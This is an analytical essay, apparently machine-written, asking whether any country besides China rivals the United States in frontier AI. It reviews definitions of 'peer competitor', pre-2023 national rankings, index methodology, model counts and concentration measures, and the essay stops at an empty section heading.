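# Does the United States have a peer competitor in frontier AI besides China?

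## What would make a country a peer competitor in frontier AI?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability available at a given date. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the leading systems, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba follow some months behind. Many analysts now think no other country belongs in this group. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper on AI and cyber security, calls the United States and China "producer states" and all others, to varying degrees, "dependent states". Judging whether a third country could join the producers requires some idea of what it takes to build these systems and a clear sense of "peer competitor", a phrase that began in American military planning.

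### How companies build a frontier model

Work on a model begins with pretraining. The developer trains a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, to predict the next fragment of text or code. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

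As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations for each parameter in use, per token (fragment of text) of training data. A model that uses one trillion parameters at each step and trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, sustains perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 30,000 of them would need a little over three months.

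After pretraining, the model can continue almost any document but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers use post-training to make it useful. They show it examples of good answers, reward the answers people prefer, and train it on many problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Some also train it on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. Distillation can bring a weaker developer close to a leader's results on some tasks at much lower cost, but only after the leader has built the stronger model.

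Deploying a model also takes computing power. Every answer uses some, and an AI agent that works on a task for hours uses far more than a chatbot that replies once. A company with hundreds of millions of users needs enough chips to serve them and train the next model at the same time. Working "at scale" means training frontier systems repeatedly and serving them to very large numbers of people.

All of this draws on five inputs:

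- Chips made for AI, together with fast memory. Nvidia's lead the market, though Google, Amazon and China's Huawei design their own. The supply of chips, usually called "compute", is the input that governments have found easiest to control.
- Electric power, and data centres with the grid connections and cooling to use it.
- Capital. Training a leading model costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and developers have borrowed heavily to keep up.
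- Researchers and engineers, a fairly small group of people who move between companies and countries.
- Data, meaning text and code from the internet, licensed archives and, more and more, tasks that experts write for post-training.

Money helps with the other four, but only where sellers and their governments allow the sale. A good research team can get more out of a limited supply of chips, up to a point.

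### The term "peer competitor"

American defence planners adopted the phrase "peer competitor" after the Soviet Union's collapse left them without an equal to plan against. Defence Secretary Cohen (1997) wrote in the *Report of the Quadrennial Defense Review* that he expected no "global peer competitor" before 2015. He described such a competitor as a state able to challenge the United States militarily around the world, as the Soviet Union had. He noted that some people saw Russia and China as candidates after 2015.

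RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, developed the idea more fully in *The Emergence of Peer Competitors* (Szayna, Byman and colleagues, 2001). The report models how a "hegemon", the dominant global power, interacts with a "proto-peer", a state that could become a peer. The proto-peer looks for ways to gather power while the hegemon decides how hard to resist. Too much confrontation may turn a neutral state into an enemy, while too much accommodation may speed a competitor's rise.

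In a draft Wikipedia article on the term, the editor Jasonkwe quotes more of the RAND definition. Under that definition, a peer competitor can be a single state or a group of challengers. It must be able and willing to challenge the United States around the world over a long period, and be strong enough that nobody could be sure who would win a conflict, however well Washington used its resources. Some writers use a lower threshold and count a state that could dominate only Europe or only Asia.

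The term's use is more instructive than its definition. *Russia Is a Rogue, Not a Peer* (Dobbins, Shatz and Wyne, 2018) classed China as a peer competitor and Russia as neither a peer nor a near-peer. Russia had an enormous nuclear arsenal and nearly as many researchers per person as the European Union. But its economy in 2017 was about an eighth the size of China's at market exchange rates, its population was shrinking, and RAND's analysts expected the gap to widen. One formidable asset did not make Russia a peer without a base that could keep producing more, and the same reasoning applies to a country that has produced one impressive AI model.

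Defence writers reserve the term "peer competitor" for adversaries, so they do not use it of Britain or France, however strong their forces. Applying that restriction to AI would rule out most of the plausible candidates for third place in advance, because they are American allies. The definition used here therefore does not require hostility. A peer competitor in AI is a state able to contest another's position in the field over time, so that the outcome is in doubt.

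Private companies also make it harder to define a peer competitor, because they build most frontier models, with investors' money and for customers in many countries. A state owns its navy, but it can host a great deal of AI talent without being able to direct any of it. A foreign company can acquire an AI firm, the firm's staff can emigrate, and its chips may come from a supplier under another government's export rules.

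It is also unclear what countries are competing for. Anton Leicht, in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), describes competing views inside both the American and the Chinese governments. In these views, AI is a source of military advantage, a resource like oil whose main supplier can influence the world economy, or a means of binding other countries into a sphere of influence. A country selling cheap and fairly good models might compete well for markets while remaining far behind in cyber warfare. Whether it counted as a peer would depend on which of these contests mattered.

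### Middle powers

Writers on AI usually call the countries below the top two "middle powers". International relations scholars have no settled definition of the term, and variously look to military strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies and how a state describes itself. AI writers use it more narrowly. In the AI Frontiers essay, Leicht uses it for advanced economies that could find a niche or a source of leverage in a world dominated by great AI powers. He suggests the G20 without the United States and China as shorthand. He argues that any strategy these countries choose depends on access to compute, model weights (the trained parameters) and finished systems, none of which they control.

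Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, define a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage, through its market, regional influence or regulation, over how companies deploy AI. They do not use wealth as a criterion because a focus on advanced economies would leave out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers. They identify frontier developers using the SB 53 threshold of 10²⁶ operations and outside estimates of training compute as of 30 July 2026. France and Canada were borderline cases because Mistral AI, in Paris, and Cohere, in Toronto, train general-purpose models, but the estimates put both companies below the threshold.

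This definition suits a study of regulation, since a government that hosts no frontier developer has to govern models made by foreign companies. It is a poor starting point for asking which countries could reach the frontier, because it makes "no middle power builds frontier AI" true by definition. If a South Korean company trained a frontier model next year, South Korea would no longer count as a middle power.

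Another problem with the threshold is that it stays fixed as the frontier advances. As training budgets grow, companies in several countries may pass 10²⁶ operations while remaining well behind the leaders. Better methods or distillation can also produce a strong model with fewer operations than the threshold.

A more useful definition of a middle power is an advanced or large economy, other than the United States and China, that has real AI capacity but no independently controlled frontier developer.

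### Capability, scale and independence

Three tests can supply the evidence. The capability test measures how many months or years a country's best models lag behind the best in the world. This is more informative than rank, because the third-best country might be three months behind or three years. The model's origin also matters. A company may earn a high score by downloading another developer's open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can obtain) and training it a little further, but this demonstrates much less capability than training a model from scratch.

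An average can also conceal large differences between tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026. Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model on a test of 41 software vulnerabilities, but it achieved the most severe kind of break-in on none of them, while the best closed American models achieved it on about twenty on average. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the figures compare maximum ability rather than what ordinary customers could do.

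To pass the scale test, a country must be able to train and serve successive generations of models, so the growth in costs matters more than the cost of any single model. If spending at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, a competitive training run will cost 8 to 43 times as much after three years. A government grant that pays for one good model today would cover a small fraction of that cost.

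One counterargument comes from an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, which argued that leading AI companies had "no moat", meaning nothing that would stop others from catching up. The memo had a point about methods, since ideas spread quickly and open-weight models spread even faster. Its argument is harder to apply to chips and power stations, which are the main concern of the scale test.

A country passes the independence test if no other government could stop its developers. Another government could do so through its authority over the company that owns them, by blocking chip exports, or by cutting off access to a foreign model they rely on. A Biden-era US rule, since rescinded, let only certain countries import frontier chips in large numbers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed licensing rules that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide.

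No country would pass this test if it required complete self-sufficiency. Even the United States depends on Taiwanese factories for its most advanced chips, and those factories depend on Dutch machines. The test is whether a foreign government could shut a developer down, not just slow it down.

"Sovereign AI" is the usual name for government-backed efforts to hold computing power, models or data under national control. These efforts often aim for less than independence at the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski think that states with little AI capacity can realistically gain control over how they run and govern models within their borders, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

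### Deciding whose model it is

All of these tests require assigning each model to a country, whether by where the researchers work, who owns the developer, or whose law controls it. Schwab and colleagues use the location of the developer's headquarters. The research group Epoch AI lists each model under the country of the organisation that made it.

Most companies belong to the same country whether they are classified by where their researchers work or by who owns them. The choice matters a great deal for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. A count of researchers favours Britain, while ownership points to the United States. The law can also make access to a model depend on the user's nationality, even in the country that produced it. The American directive of June 2026 applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as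 well as to customers abroad.

Control is the most relevant of the three for a contest between states, because it determines who can order a developer to stop. Ownership is often a good guide to control, though an owner must also obey governments. The researchers' location affects what a country might build if the owner left or the law changed. A country with many researchers but no control of a developer might be what RAND calls a proto-peer.

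### Why China is the yardstick

China is the one established rival by these measures, although it has not led. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Chinese developers have kept up that pursuit through several generations of models, which is good evidence that they have the scale to compete. They are also Chinese-owned and subject to Chinese law. American chip controls have limited their computing power, but the US government cannot shut them down.

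A country that is always behind can still be a peer competitor, because the military usage of the term never required equality. When Dobbins and colleagues called China a peer competitor in 2018, its economy was less than two-thirds the size of the American one at market exchange rates.

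## How were Britain, France and others ranked before 2023?

Between 2017 and 2022, official reports and published rankings often put Britain third in the world for AI, behind the United States and China. Comparisons that treated the European Union as a single economy ranked it third instead. These assessments were based mostly on researchers, papers, start-ups and investment, and few measured a country's ability to train one leading model after another and serve each to millions of people. The omission mattered less then, because a leading model cost far less to train.

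### Britain's claim to third place

In 2017 the British government asked Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive, how to expand the country's AI industry. They estimated that more than 200 start-ups and smaller companies were developing AI products in Britain, some with a reputation as the most innovative in the world. Their recommendations dealt mainly with skills, research and access to data.

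The House of Lords committee report *AI in the UK* (2018) concluded that Britain was well placed to be among the world's leaders in developing AI. It cited Goldman Sachs estimates of AI investment from the start of 2012 to the middle of 2016, which put the United States first with $18.2 billion and China second with $2.6 billion. Britain came third with $850 million, less than 5 per cent of the American total. Microsoft told the committee that Britain had produced 7,000 computer science graduates in a year when China and India each produced 300,000.

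The committee thought Britain unlikely to rival American or Chinese investment and saw Germany and Canada as closer comparisons. It called vague talk of Britain "leading" in AI "unrealistic and unhelpful", and wanted the country to specialise in the ethics and governance of AI, where its universities, law firms and civic institutions would matter more. Pesenti told the committee that Britain was too small to be the best at everything. Lord Giddens, who had sat on the committee, said in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018) that Britain could not hope to compete with China or the United States on overall investment but could still be a pioneer.

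Three years later, ministers made a much bolder claim in the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), which called Britain "a global superpower in AI". As evidence, the strategy cited Britain's third-place rankings for private investment in AI companies in 2020, the number of such companies, and citations of AI papers per head of population. British firms that made or adopted AI raised £1.78 billion in 2020, almost twice as much as French and German firms combined. At the launch, the technology minister Chris Philp said that Britain was "ranked third in the world", Computer Weekly reported.

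The best-known ranking of this kind was the Global AI Index, which Tortoise Media, a British news company, first published in December 2019. Tortoise ranked Britain third in that edition and again in 2020. Britain's lead over Canada and South Korea in 2020 was only slight, according to Raconteur's *Will the new national strategy make the UK an AI superpower*.

The UK Government strategy also contained reasons to doubt the word "superpower". It acknowledged a recent government finding that Britain's large-scale computing lagged behind that of the United States, China, Japan and Germany, and promised a review of how much the country needed. It cited a warning from the AI Council, the government's own advisers, that AI companies were struggling to raise later rounds of funding and to grow under British ownership. Its leading example of British research was AlphaFold, a system for predicting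 the shapes of proteins made by DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014.

### France, Canada and Germany

The French government had no comparable rank to advertise. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, led its review of AI policy. His report, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018), put the United States and China at the front of the field, with investment far above Europe's. He thought Canada, Britain and Israel also held strong positions. France had excellent mathematicians and AI researchers, but its industry did not always turn their work into products. Villani worried that France and Europe were already becoming "digital colonies", a phrase from a 2013 French parliamentary report. He wanted the state to concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence.

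President Macron followed the review with a plan to spend €1.5 billion on AI by 2022, as reported in European Scientist's *Europe trapped in the artificial intelligence paradox*. Canada's strategy was smaller. The House of Lords committee noted that Canada had set aside C$125 million to found three AI institutes and attract researchers. Germany's plan focused mainly on using AI in factories and manufactured goods. Wolfgang Wahlster, who ran the German Research Center for AI, told the committee that this was quite different from the American approach, which relied more on internet services.

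The order of these countries depended heavily on the measure. *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot, 2019), from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank on data and technology policy, counted 9,441 AI researchers in Germany, 7,998 in Britain and 6,395 in France. It used a broad definition that included anyone with an AI paper or patent from the previous ten years. The 2021 update (Castro and McLaughlin) gave a different order for start-ups, with Britain and Canada each ahead of China. It reported that CB Insights, a market research firm, had chosen 65 American companies, eight British, eight Canadian, six Chinese, two German and one French for its list of the world's 100 best AI start-ups.

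### Russia's standing

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". People still quote the remark as evidence of an AI race. The House of Lords committee pointed out that he also said Russia would share its knowledge with other countries if it became the leader, as it did with nuclear technology.

American analysts did not think the remark meant Russia was close to leading. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs American lawmakers, described Russian plans for military robots in its papers on AI and national security from these years, but judged that Russia lagged well behind the United States and China. Castro and colleagues left Russia out of their comparison, choosing the United States, China and the EU because these were the largest economies and consistently outperformed all others on their measures. RAND's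 analysts had reached a similar view of Russian power in general.

### Early versions of the two-country view

Some writers had already concluded that only the United States and China mattered. The most influential was Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), he argued that researchers had already made the main discovery, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. To apply it across the economy, he thought, a country needed plentiful data, determined entrepreneurs, competent engineers and a helpful government more than it needed a few brilliant scientists. He believed the United States and China had all of these on a scale that no other country could match. The seven companies he considered the giants of AI were all American or Chinese.

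Lee's forecast has proved more accurate than his reasons for it. He expected consumer data, such as records of payments and food deliveries, to be decisive and elite research to matter less as the technology matured. Developers of frontier models have since trained mainly on text and code, and have competed fiercely for both top researchers and chips. But he saw early that excellent laboratories would not be enough for a country without very large technology companies. The House of Lords committee had also noticed the concentration of data in a few large companies. Its witnesses most often named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft as holding dominant stores of data, and occasionally mentioned IBM, Samsung, Alibaba and Tencent, none of which is European.

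In March 2021, the US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, also concluded that the contest was between the United States and China. It warned that China had the talent, resources and ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. The commission treated Britain and the other allies as coalition partners and hardly considered whether one of them might become a competitor.

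The Center for Data Innovation, by contrast, compared only the United States, China and the EU. Castro and colleagues gave the United States 44.2 points out of 100 in 2019, China 32.3 and the EU 23.5. In the update, Castro and McLaughlin gave them 44.6, 32.0 and 23.3. Both editions included Britain in the EU's score, and it contributed a great deal to the total. British firms received 57 per cent of the money invested in EU AI companies in 2019, which works out at about $1.8 billion. Firms in all the other member states together received about $1.4 billion, while those in China received $5.6 billion and those in the United States $14.3 billion.

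### How an index produces a high rank

The Center's method is simple enough to follow by hand, which makes it a useful guide to indices of this type. Castro and colleagues chose about 30 indicators and gave each a weight of between 2 and 5 points, according to their own view of its importance. They then divided the points for each indicator among the three economies in proportion to their shares:

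score = weight × (the economy's figure ÷ the sum of all three figures)

The number of AI researchers, for example, was worth 5 points. The EU had 43,064 of them, the United States 28,536 and China 18,232. The EU's share of the total was about 48 per cent, so it received 2.4 points. For a few indicators without reliable numbers, the analysts ranked the three and divided the points in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1.

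The table shows a shorter index covering only talent, papers, start-ups and government strategy. The first three use the 2019 scores. The Center did not score government strategy, though Tortoise did, so the table adds it as a hypothetical indicator worth 5 points, using the Center's rule for ranked items. China ranks first on strategy because it had a national plan to lead the world by 2030. The EU is second because it had a co-ordinated plan, and the United States is third because its government had been slow to produce a national strategy.

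| Indicator | Weight | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 5 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Top AI researchers, by citations | 5 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| AI papers | 5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| AI start-ups | 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Government strategy (hypothetical) | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **24** | **6.4** | **9.5** | **8.1** |

The European Union leads the world in AI on this index. It would still lead without the strategy indicator, with 7.8 points to 7.3 for the United States and 3.9 for China. The data are genuine and each indicator looks sensible on its own, but none depends on whether anyone in Europe had trained a leading model or had the chips to do so.

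The same was true of the full index. Hardware carried 10 of the 100 points, and supercomputers only 4 of those. Fixed broadband subscriptions also carried 4 points, and the number of people using mobile payments carried 3. China ranked second largely because of such measures. It trailed the EU on talent, research and development, but overtook it by scoring 11.6 points to 5.4 on data and 7.7 to 1.3 on the use of AI by businesses. Later events also put China ahead of Europe, but the index did so partly because so many people in China used mobile payments.

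Another problem with adding up scores is that a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. A country with superb researchers and hardly any chips cannot train a frontier model. Yet if one country scores 90 out of 100 for talent and 10 for chips, and another scores 50 for each, both average 50. If the index multiplied the two scores and took the square root, the first country would get 30 and the second would still get 50. That formula is also somewhat arbitrary, but it reflects how the inputs depend on one another.

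Adjusting for population can also change the order. When Castro and colleagues divided their figures by the size of each workforce, the EU moved into second place with 24.3 points and China fell to third with 17.5. The British government's claim about citations per head used the same kind of adjustment. This is a fair way to judge how productive a research system is, and it raises the ranking of small countries that do well with limited resources. But the number of chips a training run needs doesn't depend on the country's population.

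### Stanford's count for 2022

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, offered a more direct measure because it counted actual systems. The 2023 edition listed 16 significant machine learning systems from the United States in 2022, eight from Britain and three from China, which put Britain second in the world.

Epoch AI compiled the list and included a system if it advanced the state of the art, had historical importance or attracted many citations. These criteria identify influential research, but they don't require a system to be general-purpose, have users or meet a minimum size or cost. Choosing by influence may also have favoured laboratories that published openly in English. The numbers were so small that a few decisions about what to include could have changed the order.

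Stanford assigned systems to countries based on the institutions of the researchers who built them, so DeepMind's work in London could count as British. In 2022 the laboratory released the language model Chinchilla, the image-and-text model Flamingo, the programming system AlphaCode, and Gato, a single model that could play video games and control a robot arm. Britain's eight systems therefore reflect where researchers worked more than who controlled the results. The lead over China was gone by 2024, when Stanford counted 15 notable models from China and three from all of Europe, according to Euronews' *Which country is winning the race to be the world's AI leader?* (2025).

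### Research strength when training was cheap

Chinchilla shows how little compute it still took to enter the field. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law. A cluster of 30,000 Nvidia H100s could have done this in about 14 hours.

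The dollar costs were correspondingly small. The 2023 AI Index put the cost of training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at about $50,000, and that of PaLM, Google's largest model of 2022, at about $8 million. British AI firms had raised enough in 2020 to pay for more than 200 training runs like PaLM's. Salaries, failed experiments and buying the chips would have added a great deal, so few of these firms could have built such a model. Still, a medium-sized economy could have afforded one. Good researchers with good ideas were scarcer than money, and Britain, Canada and France had plenty of them.

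Most pre-2023 rankings were therefore fairly accurate measures of research and young companies. Britain had the strongest group of AI start-ups in Europe and attracted more investment than France or Germany. But these facts were not evidence of lasting power in AI, as British ministers implied when they used the word "superpower". The House of Lords committee avoided that mistake when it looked at much the same strengths in 2018, because it considered the gap between second and third place as well as the rank.

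The later rise in costs does not fully excuse the ministers either, since their own officials had seen it coming. The UK Government strategy included an OpenAI chart in which the computing power used for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than tenfold a year. Later estimates were lower, but still several-fold a year. The same officials admitted that Britain already lagged in computing, so at either rate it would need enormous investment just to keep its place.

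Analysts have since given computing power much more weight. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2025) called it the clearest measure of a country's ability to develop and deploy AI. Data centres vary in size, so the power they can draw is a better guide to scale than their number. The economists cited an estimate of 484 data centres in Britain in 2024 and 379 in China. But new data centres added 0.2 gigawatts of capacity in Britain that year, compared with 5.8 in the United States.

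## When and why did assessments narrow to two countries?

Most assessments narrowed to two countries between late 2024 and early 2026. In November 2024, the *Global AI Power Rankings* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI still ranked Britain third in the world. By May 2026, American intelligence officials, several think tanks and the largest US bank were all describing AI as mainly a contest between the United States and China. This was partly because American and Chinese companies had pulled ahead of the rest, and partly because analysts were paying less attention to papers and start-ups and more to who was releasing leading models.

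### Stanford's model counts

Stanford's AI Index shows the change most simply. Its count for 2022 put Britain ahead of China. The table gives the number of notable models released each year, as published in each edition, with both versions of the figure for 2025.

| Year of release | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 61 | 15 | 21 (EU only) |
| 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| 2025, first version | 50 | 30 | 2 |
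| 2025, revised | 59 | 35 | 2 |

The figure of 21 European Union models for 2023 comes from the AI Index's 2024 edition. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) repeats the American and Chinese model counts for 2023 and 2024, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* adds Europe's count of three for 2024.

In 2023, the EU still produced more notable models than China. Two years later, Britain, France and Canada had one each, and South Korea had moved into third place with eight, half of them from one company lab, LG AI Research. Europe's count fell by six-sevenths between 2023 and 2024. European AI research did not shrink that much, so changes in which models Epoch AI selected for the list probably account for some of the fall.

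Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where at least one author's institution is based, which favors countries with only a minor role in a model. A model whose authors work in Paris and California counts once for France and once for the United States. In the revised figures for 2025, eight places have a total of 107 credits from a list of 102 models, so at least five of the credits must be repeats.

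It is odd that Britain is credited with only one model under this rule. Google released 14 notable models in 2025, a count that includes models from DeepMind in London. The list seems to credit DeepMind's models to the United States for its ownership more often than to Britain for its staff, which would explain part of Britain's fall from eight systems in 2022.

Comparing one year with another is risky because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list, including old ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* first used the list as of 12 February 2026, which credited South Korea with five models. The revised version used the list as of 22 April. In those ten weeks, the total for 2025 rose by seven models, from 95 to 102, but country credits rose by 18, so Epoch AI had probably also filled in missing countries for models already on the list.

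The same problem affects China's apparent surge from 15 models in 2024 to 30 in 2025. Stanford's first version reported that releases fell in every major region in 2025, which could be true only if Epoch AI had by then raised China's 2024 figure above 30. The current list has 98 models for 2024, while the American, Chinese and European counts published a year earlier add up to 58. Much of the apparent surge therefore came from late additions to the database. The ranking of countries is more reliable. In the revised figures for 2025, the United States and China have 94 of the 107 credits, and no other country has a quarter of China's total.

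### Measuring concentration by country

Economists have a standard way to summarise how far a few suppliers dominate a market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on AI supply chains, applied it to the nationality of model developers. The calculation squares each country's percentage share and adds up the results:

HHI = (first country's share)² + (second country's share)² + ...

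If one country built every model, the index would be 100², or 10,000. Two countries with equal shares would give 50² + 50², or 5,000, and four would give 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index converts it to an equivalent number of countries with equal shares, which is easier to picture.

On this measure the index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to going from 3.4 countries of equal size to 1.8. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. When Akimitsu counted by company instead, the index was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers of equal size. Many companies build advanced models, but nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

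The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released up to July, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. If each model belongs to one country, the only split that produces 5,539 is 16 models for one country, six for another and one for a third. If two of the 16 had come from the second country instead, the index would have been 4,934.

The figures for 2025 are a safer guide because the sample has 164 models, of which Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68:

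- China: (79 ÷ 164)² × 10,000 = 2,320
- United States: (68 ÷ 164)² × 10,000 = 1,719

The other 17 models add between 6 points, if each came from a different country, and 107, if they all came from one. The total is therefore between about 4,050 and 4,150, equivalent to roughly two and a half countries with equal shares. Concentration clearly increased after 2023, though the provisional figure overstates the increase.

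China ranks first in this sample and a distant second in Stanford's, although both use Epoch AI data. Akimitsu's sample is larger and evidently includes many Chinese models that did not qualify as notable. Neither count shows whose models are better, because a company that releases a model in several sizes can have several entries. Alibaba had 11 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had seven, yet Anthropic's best model led the performance rankings in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

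Usage counts have similar limits. In July 2026 Chinese models handled about 66 per cent of the activity on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many different models, and American models handled 33 per cent. As Akimitsu points out, this is a snapshot of one platform, and it leaves out everyone who uses a chatbot directly. Still, it suggests that the two-country pattern applies to the use of models as well as their development.

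### The verdicts of 2025 and 2026

By August 2025, analysts commonly divided the field into tiers. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) put the United States and China at the top as "AI superpowers" and placed Britain, France and South Korea among the middle powers, which were strong in research but did not have everything needed for frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations called the AI world "currently bipolar" but advised Washington to prepare for an uncertain distribution of power among states and other actors.

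Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) gave the bluntest version in *The AI Divide*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in February, writing that the United States and China will control the future of AI. They reported that the two countries employ 70 per cent of the world's top machine learning researchers, have most of its computing power and attract more than twice as much AI investment as all other countries combined. They named France, India and Britain as examples of states with money and capable governments but without the scale to build frontier systems alone.

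The Center for Data Innovation's 2019 comparison had ranked the EU first for top AI researchers. Definitions of a "top" researcher vary, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But by 2026, Winter-Levy and Leicht listed talent among the reasons for American and Chinese control.

US intelligence agencies published their annual threat assessment in March 2026. Tulsi Gabbard (2026), the Director of National Intelligence, told senators that China was "the most capable competitor in this field" and aimed to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the 2025 edition had already described China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030. The 2026 edition gave more space to AI.

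The threat assessment gives only limited support to the two-country view, although people often cite it as evidence. "Most capable" implies that there are other competitors, and the written report also mentioned "other global powers' robust progress in AI". More importantly, the agencies were assessing threats, so they had little reason to judge whether Britain, France or South Korea could build a frontier model. Their silence about these allies is therefore very weak evidence about what the allies can build.

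*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), offers better evidence because it examined what other countries were building. It found that American and Chinese companies had developed virtually all the top models on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer. It also tracked 184 government-backed AI projects. Most governments with a model project were adapting an existing open-weight model. The number of governments training their own from scratch had more than doubled since the end of 2024, to 21 by June 2026, but CNAS classed these models as below the frontier.

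CNAS also warned against treating the two leaders as self-sufficient. Its two-country finding covers who makes the best models and has the computing power to run them, not every part of the supply chain.

In May 2026, JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* called AI "fundamentally a two-country race". The paper was about the rivalry between the United States and China, so the phrase is closer to a premise than a finding. The paper also described the two countries as increasingly "peer competitors", but it was referring to national security in general.

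The consultancy BCG (2026) is more useful on the timing because it had done a similar study in 2024. In the earlier study, BCG found the United States clearly ahead and China gaining quickly, and concluded that companies and governments could still combine American and Chinese technology as they liked. In 2026 it still put the United States first, but thought the two countries' systems were becoming so incompatible that others might soon have to choose between them. It judged the EU the strongest of the middle powers, but far behind the leaders.

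BCG's method resembles the pre-2023 indices in some ways. It uses 19 indicators in six groups. On most indicators, the country with the highest value scores 1 and the others score in proportion. BCG then averages the results. Unlike some of the older indices, it doesn't adjust for population because, BCG argues, "competition in the supply of AI is largely a function of scale". It also measures how capable each country's models are.

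Some of BCG's scoring choices favour the middle powers. Any country that faces no formal barrier to buying advanced chips gets full marks for access to them, however few it buys, while China loses marks because of American export controls. BCG still found the middle powers far behind, which makes its conclusion more convincing.

Many of these institutions use the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be. CNAS took its estimate of the two countries' computing power from Epoch AI, and Winter-Levy and Leicht give the same figure. Stanford, BCG and Akimitsu all use Epoch AI's information on models. A serious error in Epoch AI's data would affect most of the assessments. LMArena's user votes, which are a separate source, provide a partial check, and they also rank American and Chinese models highest.

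Few of the dissenters claim that a third country is at the frontier. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, objects to the idea of a race with a winner, arguing that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a London think tank, suggest in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* that such countries specialise in one part of the supply chain. Both approaches assume that someone else will build the leading models.

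### Rankings that still name a third country

Broad national rankings have continued to put other countries near the top. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool combines 42 indicators for 36 countries, using weights chosen by a panel of experts (*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, 2024). In the late 2025 edition, the United States scored 78.60, China 36.95, India 21.59, South Korea 17.24 and Britain 16.64 (Outlook Business, *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*).

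India had climbed from seventh to third in a single year. Leading models don't explain the rise, since Stanford's chart of the main sources of notable models in 2025 does not include India. Britain's position is even harder to interpret, because the November 2024 edition ranked it third for 2023 and the later edition ranked it sixth for the same year. Stanford must have revised the data or the method.

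Tortoise's Global AI Index puts yet another country third. Chatham House lists the index's 2024 ranks, with Singapore third, Britain fourth and South Korea sixth. Raconteur's *The race for AI supremacy* gives scores of 100 for the United States, 54 for China, 32 for Singapore, 30 for Britain and 28 for France. It attributes China's lost points to a restrictive operating environment, a relative lack of AI talent and its government strategy. Italy ranked first for operating environment, which includes legislation and public trust, and Saudi Arabia ranked first for government strategy.

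The index has since grown to 93 countries and 108 indicators in its 2025 edition, published in The Observer, according to African Manager's *Tunisia drops to 85th place in Global AI Index*. More indicators give a fuller picture of how a country uses and supports AI, but they reduce the weight of the few that bear on whether it can train a frontier model.

These rankings understate the gap between China and third place. Singapore scored about three-fifths as much as China on the Tortoise index, as did India on Stanford's. But in Stanford's revised count of notable models, third-placed South Korea had less than a quarter of China's total.

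The rankings all put the United States first and China second, even though they use different indicators and weights. Third place goes to Britain, India, Singapore, South Korea or the European Union, depending on the list and the year. If another country were close to China, it would probably rank third more consistently.

### Why the other countries dropped out

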